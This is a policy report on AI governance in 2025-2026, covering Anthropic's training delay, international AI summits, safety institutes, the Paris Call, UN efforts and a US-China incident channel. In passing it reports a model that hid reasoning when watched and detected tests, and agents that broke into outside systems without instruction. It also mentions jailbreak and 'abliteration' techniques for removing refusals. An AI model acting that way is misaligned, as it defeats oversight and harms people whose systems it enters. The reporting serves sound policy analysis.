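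Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's more limited plan an attempt to curb China's development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants American companies to pause AI research first, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei, by contrast, seems to believe that careful choices at home could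 make the risk very small, which would leave less need for a deal.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the Chinese threat is a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei thinks, because the United States has a larger useful lead and other ways to restrain China. The disagreement is partly about how much time safety research needs, since half a year is valuable if researchers need a few more months but solves little if they need ten years.

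### The training delay of November 2026

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to block dangerous models. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The law would apply to every American developer at once, so none would have to slow down before the others.

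Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

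The AI Futures Project's modelling indicates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and other companies do not have to wait. Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments, so the postponed training run may start from a better design.

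A waiting period has more effect because it recurs with every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic observed a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of something that has not happened yet. They are still useful for comparing policies because the same uncertainty affects all of them.

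In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but after the second essay he thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows the original date and decides when it is ready. Anthropic had already disclosed in an October stock-market filing that it would postpone a training run for more than a month. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors could have legal consequences, but it also means that the essay did not announce a new sacrifice. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of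 the essay. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

### Which obstacles the models predicted

The race models predicted the companies' behaviour fairly well. Every company could favour a slowdown in public, but each had a strong reason to wait for the others. When Anthropic acted alone, it gave up six weeks in a race where the leading company is a few months ahead, and the world gained a few days. The careful team in the two-team example also gives up a lot for a small gain.

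Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams or agreeing on common aims, but their model has no government that could forbid either. In 2026 the companies were more willing to cooperate than the US government was. Trump wanted the United States to win, and an agreement between competitors could have broken antitrust law. A government can keep a race going after its companies have asked to slow down if it cares more than they do about beating a rival state.

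Race models also assume that a team chooses its level of safety and knows what that level is, but real developers often do not know. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An agreement to release only safe AI models would not have settled that case, because the two sides could have disagreed in good faith about what the tests showed.

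Armstrong and colleagues' race model fixes capability at the start, but AI now helps build its successors. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. A delay of a set number of weeks therefore means giving up more progress each year, and a company that keeps to it falls further behind those that do not.

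Verification is an obstacle to slowing down, and the models give different results on whether more information would help. It makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model but helps firms sustain a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit evaluators, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that neither gives them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Companies that withhold access from evaluators they invited will be even less willing to open their laboratories to a rival country's inspectors. An international limit would therefore need tests that show whether a developer is complying without revealing how its models work.

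## AI summits and the network of safety institutes

Governments held four large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. From the first to the last, the number of countries endorsing each summit's declaration roughly tripled, while the part about safety shrank from most of the text to three sentences. The government institutes that test AI models kept working, mostly under new names. Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in November 2026, at meetings in Paris and Barbados, but neither created a binding duty.

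### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the abilities of frontier models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not. The governments agreed to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ by country. They set no limits on models and no deadlines, but they expected to meet again in 2024.

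Practical cooperation was narrower from the start. On the summit's second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, discussed testing with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in an annex they announced their ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. China was outside this technical work well before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

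The ministers' statement from Seoul, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is the most specific of the summit texts. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example when a model copies itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

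Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made separate promises in Seoul called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Chinese government, however, did not join the ministers' statement.

### Paris and New Delhi

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | China | Britain | Part about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most of the text |
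| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries, EU | Yes | No | Yes | 6 of the 13 main paragraphs |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | One paragraph of three sentences |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, EU, a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three sentences, under one of seven themes |

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, does not include the thresholds promised in Seoul. In it, the governments praised the two earlier summits and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. The rest is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and development.

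The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit declaration, but for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation", while the British government cited the national interest, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. A British spokesperson also said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". In Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, similarly criticizes vague pledges of this kind as a step backwards. Britain's refusal is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

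All three powers endorsed the next declaration, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and a shared collection of testing tools that anyone may choose to use. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. This lack of commitments helps explain how the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all endorse it.

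### New names for the institutes

Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported that the American institute would evaluate the most advanced models. Ian Hogarth, who had forecast AI nationalism, chaired the British task force that became the AI Safety Institute.

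Three days after the Paris summit of 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not study bias or freedom of speech. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave it some openly national tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

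The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul text behind the network but were not founding members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

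### A joint test in ten languages

In 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, a trial run on one of Meta's open-weight models. Singapore's institute then led a larger exercise with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. It tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages.

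The teams tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

The safeguards worked better in some languages and against some types of harm than others. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so a team relying on it alone could have recorded an unsafe answer as safe. The institutes concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human reviewers need clearer instructions.

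The exercise is better evidence about test methods than about exact differences between languages. If the teams spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination had 120. Suppose a model answers safely 90% of the time. The margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 120) ≈ 0.054,

or about 5 percentage points in either direction. A gap of three points between Korean and Japanese on privacy, for example, could easily be chance.

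This work suits a network because it needs native speakers who can tell a real refusal from a bad translation, and a single institute would struggle to do it alone. It also involves few national secrets, since anyone can download the models. Sharing what a government knows about an unreleased model is much harder, and the network's published joint tests do not show that its members do so routinely.

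### Did the work change with the names?

The British institute's later work suggests that its technical programme continued after the change of name. It has since measured how well Mythos could attack networks, and it reported publicly when agents in one of its own tests acted against real people. The Bletchley governments had worried most about these dangers. The institute gave up some subjects, but it has more money than most bodies of its kind.

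CAISI also kept testing dangerous abilities, and it examined the safeguards of Fable 5 in 2026, but its choice of subjects shows the influence of its new tasks. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That result would be useful to a hospital in any country, but Lutnick presented the findings as a reason to prefer American AI. A Chinese developer, or a government that buys from one, may distrust even an accurate test if the minister responsible for the tester uses it to sell a competitor's product.

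The larger change is in American participation. The United States helped lead the network's first joint test but did not help run the multilingual one. It remained a member of the renamed network.

### Who backed the International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul, the United States and its partners said they intended to use the report to guide and align their policies where appropriate.

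About 30 countries backed the 2026 edition, including Britain, China, India, Japan, Kenya and most large European states, together with the EU, the UN and the OECD. The United States commented on drafts but declined to endorse the final version, although it had backed the first edition a year earlier. The report is not binding, so the refusal did not reduce other countries' protection. It mattered politically because the country with the most frontier developers no longer endorsed the description of the risks that China and the other backers shared.

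### The American export programme

The United States offered other countries a different kind of cooperation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export American AI as complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, with help from government lenders. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, presented the programme's main parts at the New Delhi summit, including technical volunteers to help partner countries use the technology and a scheme to include those countries' leading companies in the American packages. He also said that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

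The American package is a serious offer for a country without chips or a frontier developer, because it might provide systems that can run a tax office, for example, which a joint declaration does not. The programme could also improve security if it gives buyers well-protected data centres and prompt repairs.

It competes with the summits' approach because the relationship is between a seller and its customers. A partner gets technology but has no say in how the developer tests the next model and no automatic right to be told about failures. A customer that had rebuilt its ministries around an American package after the New Delhi summit would have been badly exposed four months later, when Lutnick sent his letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two approaches would be compatible if export contracts required the supplier to share test results, report incidents and give notice before a cut-off.

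### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, many of them by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

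The list of signatories grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The text also changed slightly. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

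The declaration is not legally binding, and some of its promises are firmer than others. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to having a way of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The mention of internal use matters because the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents that summer happened during internal tests. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". On open-weight models, they merely acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique that edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests.

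Governments commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. They and the other signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would let a Finnish regulator compare a French test with a British one. They commit to less on incidents, where they recognise the value of sharing warnings and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. In 2024, the leaders in Seoul had already listed incident monitoring as a possible joint task.

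The strictest-sounding promise is to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so its effect depends on those authorities. Developers that sell in the EU must already obey the AI Act, while the federal standards for frontier models in the United States are voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, supports the content but expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

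Countries could sign and still pursue their own AI ambitions. Weeks earlier, Canada had announced a 1.6 billion dollar investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer that also signed. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Canada would not wait for others to decide AI's future. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could supervise models differently. Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise and planned to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

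Macron has since proposed giving the declaration force by requiring developers to accept its principles before they can sell in a country's market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The EU already uses access to its market in this way, but a smaller country that tried it alone might lose access to the best models.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the one-year request

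The UN created two bodies in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess evidence and publish reports. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments, companies and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres described the Dialogue's aims as safe systems, compatible national rules and open innovation (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*). Neither body can order a state or a company to do anything.

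Their main advantage is that every country can take part. Guterres said that 111 of the countries participating in the first full Dialogue, in July 2026, had never before contributed to an AI debate.

On 23 November Guterres went further at an AI safety summit that the UN held with Barbados. He asked states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's joint call was only for states to begin discussions.

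The framework would combine safety tests, common standards, independent checks of advanced models and reports of serious incidents across borders. Guterres wants national rules that work together, without one set of rules for everyone. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. So even if states meet the deadline, the framework may not bind them.

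Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no sign that Washington or Beijing would join. It also reports that Guterres wants about $3 billion for a fund to help poorer countries build AI expertise, but that the summit's declaration names no donors. His term ends in December, and the UN had not yet chosen a successor when he spoke.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants any AI that her government buys to come with a switch that lets Barbados stop it, and she wants a developer to pay if its agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. Her proposal would give the customer the kind of power over a model that Washington used in June. A small state can write that power into a contract without waiting for a treaty, if the supplier wants its business.

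### Why safety lost ground between 2023 and early 2026

The change of government in Washington explains much of American behaviour. The US refused to sign the Paris declaration three weeks after Trump took office, and within 13 months it had also renamed its safety institute, voted against the UN panel and did not endorse Bengio's report. In Paris, Vance said that the administration wanted the most powerful AI in the world and rules that promote development, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*.

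The summits had begun to change before the 2024 US election, so the new administration cannot be the whole cause. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", and France had chosen a broader agenda for it.

Economic interests better explain the French and Indian summits. Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment around the Paris summit, and the EU announced plans for 200 billion. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the New Delhi summit, the first in the global South, closed with a 200-billion-dollar boost. A host seeking investors has reason to talk about opportunity. Most of the new participants also don't build frontier models, and many worry more about missing AI's benefits than about controlling its most advanced forms.

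A larger guest list does not have to weaken a declaration, because countries that depend on AI built abroad have a strong interest in its safety. Barbados builds no frontier models, yet it hosted a summit on safety. By November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed Norway and Finland's call to control frontier models. The hosts' priorities probably mattered more than the number of guests.

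National competition was present throughout. The United States had been restricting chip sales to China for a year when both countries endorsed the Bletchley text. Rivalry therefore cannot explain the change by itself, but it helps explain why neither power has accepted outside checks. Guterres warned in Barbados of a race to the bottom on safety standards, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

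Doubts about the risks may also have played a part. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a "decisive shift" away from "theoretical hazards". The hazards were easier to see as theoretical in February 2026, before Mythos and the attacks by AI agents. If doubt had been the main obstacle in Washington, those events should have brought the United States back. They did change its domestic policy. The administration restricted two models in June and had six companies sign a safety accord in September, but it still did not sign the Paris Call. It apparently accepts that some AI models are dangerous but wants to deal with them alone.

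### Would a crisis bring agreement?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March 2026 by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Events in the following months partly tested this argument.

Attention did rise with the danger. At the UN's high-level week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. The Paris Call came less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack, and its signatories mention "AI control incidents" but accepted no binding limits. Chatham House could answer that the summer's incidents were too small. That may be right, but nobody has said how large a crisis would have to be, so any failure to agree can look like proof that the crisis was too small.

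A scare can also make governments cooperate less. When officials in Washington learned of a weakness in Fable 5, they cut off every foreign user. As far as is publicly known, they did not consult any network of institutes first. In a worse emergency, a government might keep its test results secret or seize its developers' computing power for its own defence.

The argument gives governments a reason to prepare, even if they expect no agreement soon. In an emergency they would need a common way to classify incidents, contacts they can reach at any hour, and people able to investigate. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

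## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, such as an agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. They did so while competing for the lead in AI and arguing over chips. Neither government has publicly defined an incident or named the people who would answer a call, so the channel is still mostly a plan.

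### Contacts before September 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. The White House cited the risks of advanced systems, while the Chinese statement was vaguer and listed AI alongside topics like counter-narcotics, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, although their statement was not binding, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024). It also left open how AI may be used to inform those decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials discuss how AI is starting to enter early-warning systems, where it could influence a president who still makes the final decision.

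No second round of talks appears to have taken place before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He and Xi then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### What the governments wrote down in September

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September to prepare for a summit. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Business Standard, *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

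Xi visited the White House four days later, and on 26 September both governments published short accounts of the results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account, which announced a "communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described both steps in almost the same words. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the ministry also announced a memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' armed forces.

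The two governments' accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI". This difference is harmless in itself, but a disagreement over the word "incident" would matter much more.

The leaders also presented their aims differently. *Always under human control* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of their conversation, in which Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse. Trump reportedly agreed that they should cooperate more, but hours earlier he had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, then warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue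 and incident channel*).

### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. No written agreement on AI from the meeting has become public, so outsiders must rely on accounts from officials and state media.

| Subject | Form | American account | Chinese account |
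|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Written, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Regular talks | Written, September | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Military crisis communication | Written, September | Faster work on it | A memorandum that both sides will sign |
| Human control | Remarks, November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI always stays under human control; no specific mention of the military |
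| Joint safeguards | Remarks, November | Trump says the leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" | Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks |

The commitment on military decisions comes from a television interview that Bessent gave the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first commitment but not the second. Rediff (2026) reports both Bessent's words and those of the Chinese state news agency, which said only that AI should remain under human control.

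Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai warned of this problem before the September summit. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the phrase to justify different amounts of automation.

Human involvement may also fail to prevent a disaster. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship. People requested the report and acted on it, so a rule requiring human involvement would not have stopped them. A useful rule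 would also require somebody to check the model's claims against other evidence.

Trump announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November. He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Eight days later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

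### What counts as an incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and a channel could be useful in incidents like this. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked an Australian government data portal. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack. If the agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, officials in Beijing might have assumed that Washington had sent them. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no attack was under way.

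Officials first need to know which incidents warrant a call. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, failed safeguards against biological misuse, and behaviour outside intended limits.

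That last item could produce a great many calls, since each of the 19 unauthorised actions in the British safety institute's July test could count as behaviour outside intended limits. Bessent's criterion, whether an incident could affect national security, would produce fewer calls, but each government would decide what its own security covers. The breach of Hugging Face might not have met that criterion.

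A definition based on effects abroad would be easier to apply. For example, each government could promise to call when an AI system under its jurisdiction has entered computers in the other country, or probably soon will. Officials would not have to work out the system's motives or judge how dangerous the model is before calling. This rule would not cover the false report about the Chinese ship, which involved no intrusion. The channel would therefore also need to take questions, so that an American officer could ask about a ship before anyone boarded it.

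### Who answers, and how fast

The two countries already have a military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, but Chinese officials did not answer American calls when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with Washington until their top leaders have decided on a response, which can take days. China also left the line unused during US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, according to Logogram's July 2026 recommendations, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

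Experts from both countries warn that after an AI incident, a government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked, for instance if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network. Defensive software could escalate the incident. Jiang describes a case in which one country's AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened.

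The GCSP article recommends that companies report serious incidents within about 72 hours, as New York's frontier AI law requires. That is reasonable for an investigation but far too slow for a crisis. The two governments could instead send each other a short warning at once and a fuller report within three days. In the warning, a government might state only that an AI system had escaped, that nobody had ordered an attack, and that an investigation had begun. A Chinese duty officer could receive such a message without waiting for the leadership to choose a reply.

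It is also unclear who should answer calls on the channel. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department works on AI. The United States has no equivalent office and divides the subject among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who proposed the channel, may be a good negotiator with Beijing, but he would be an unusual contact for an emergency such as an intrusion into a missile base.

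The first person to notice an incident will often work for a company. If OpenAI's agents escaped, for example, the company would have to discover this and tell American officials before they could warn anyone in Beijing. The company would need a legal duty to report quickly, or at least a strong habit of doing so. Otherwise officials would have nothing to pass on over the hotline, however well staffed it was.

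### How to show that an intrusion was not an attack

A government that had ordered an attack might also call to say it was an accident. The receiving side therefore has to ask how much more likely an innocent government is to send the same message:

odds of an attack after the message = odds before × (chance that an attacker sends it ÷ chance that an innocent government sends it).

Suppose Chinese officials initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. If an innocent government would always deny an attack and a guilty one would deny it 80% of the time, a denial should lower the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 44%.

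Now suppose the Americans also send records of what the agents did, the addresses they are using and a way to stop them. An innocent government may not have the records, so it might manage this 70% of the time, while an attacker might expose its own operation this way only 5% of the time. The odds of an attack fall to 0.05 / 0.7 ≈ 0.07, a probability of about 7%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why evidence that would ruin a real attack should reduce suspicion much more than a denial.

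An early warning from Washington is convincing because it reveals an intrusion that Beijing has not yet noticed, which gives up the secrecy most attacks depend on.

Agreeing on limits in advance could also reduce suspicion between the two countries. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. If each side believed that the other kept such rules, it would have more reason to suspect a malfunction rather than an attack when it found an AI agent in a hospital network. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

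Records of an escaped agent are sensitive, however, because they can reveal how a company tests its models, how capable those models are and which weaknesses the agent found in the other country's systems. Before an incident occurs, governments need to decide what they would share, since nobody will have time to negotiate afterwards.

### What rivals can safely work on together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine this problem more generally. They identify four risks of joint safety work: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then compare four kinds of cooperation.

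| Area | Example | Main reason for confidence or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Checks a claim that a developer has already made, but inspectors might see other secrets |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | Mostly writes down existing knowledge, but states may push standards that favour their own companies |
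| Shared infrastructure | Running a joint computing centre | A partner could tamper with it or use it to build more capable AI |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can attack a network | Good test methods can reveal how to get more out of a model |

Evaluations can be dangerous because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and a method that does this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as an instruction and is now part of how some reasoning models work. Tests of cyberattacks can also reveal details of a country's networks. Tests for false or biased answers carry less of this risk.

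Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols less challenging areas for rivals to cooperate on. Verification can be limited to information that both sides have agreed to reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries allowed foreign aircraft to photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden backdoors, partners could develop verification software in public and pay outsiders to find faults in it.

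By this reasoning, the incident channel is a good place to start. A common definition and a standard report form are protocols, and neither side has to open a model to the other. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is also fairly safe if officials discuss when to test and who should do it, but riskier if they exchange the hacking tests themselves.

The analysis covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later research. This omission matters because protocols are safe partly because they demand little. A shared definition of an incident, for example, would not slow anyone's AI development. Verification could support real limits on training, but Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for checking compute use as still at an early stage, and any such method would have to withstand deliberate tampering. A joint slowdown would therefore most need verification, which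 is harder to cooperate on today than protocols are.

### Chinese safety measures

Talks about testing and reporting are easier if both countries already do some of each. According to the GCSP article, the Chinese standards committee TC260 has an AI safety framework with a separate tier for advanced systems, with a threshold near 10^26 FLOP. A framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia requires tests for extreme risks before release. Chinese frameworks also call for quick reports of serious incidents. Bucknall and colleagues note that 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024, which a government-linked research institute had organised.

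These measures resemble American ones, such as the voluntary government review before a model's release and the state laws on incident reports. According to the article, governments with very different political systems worry about the same four dangers, which nearly match those in the EU's Code of Practice. But similar documents do not prove that the rules are applied similarly, and outsiders rarely learn how a Chinese safety rule has affected a particular model.

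Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is an exception. The company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Its failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points).

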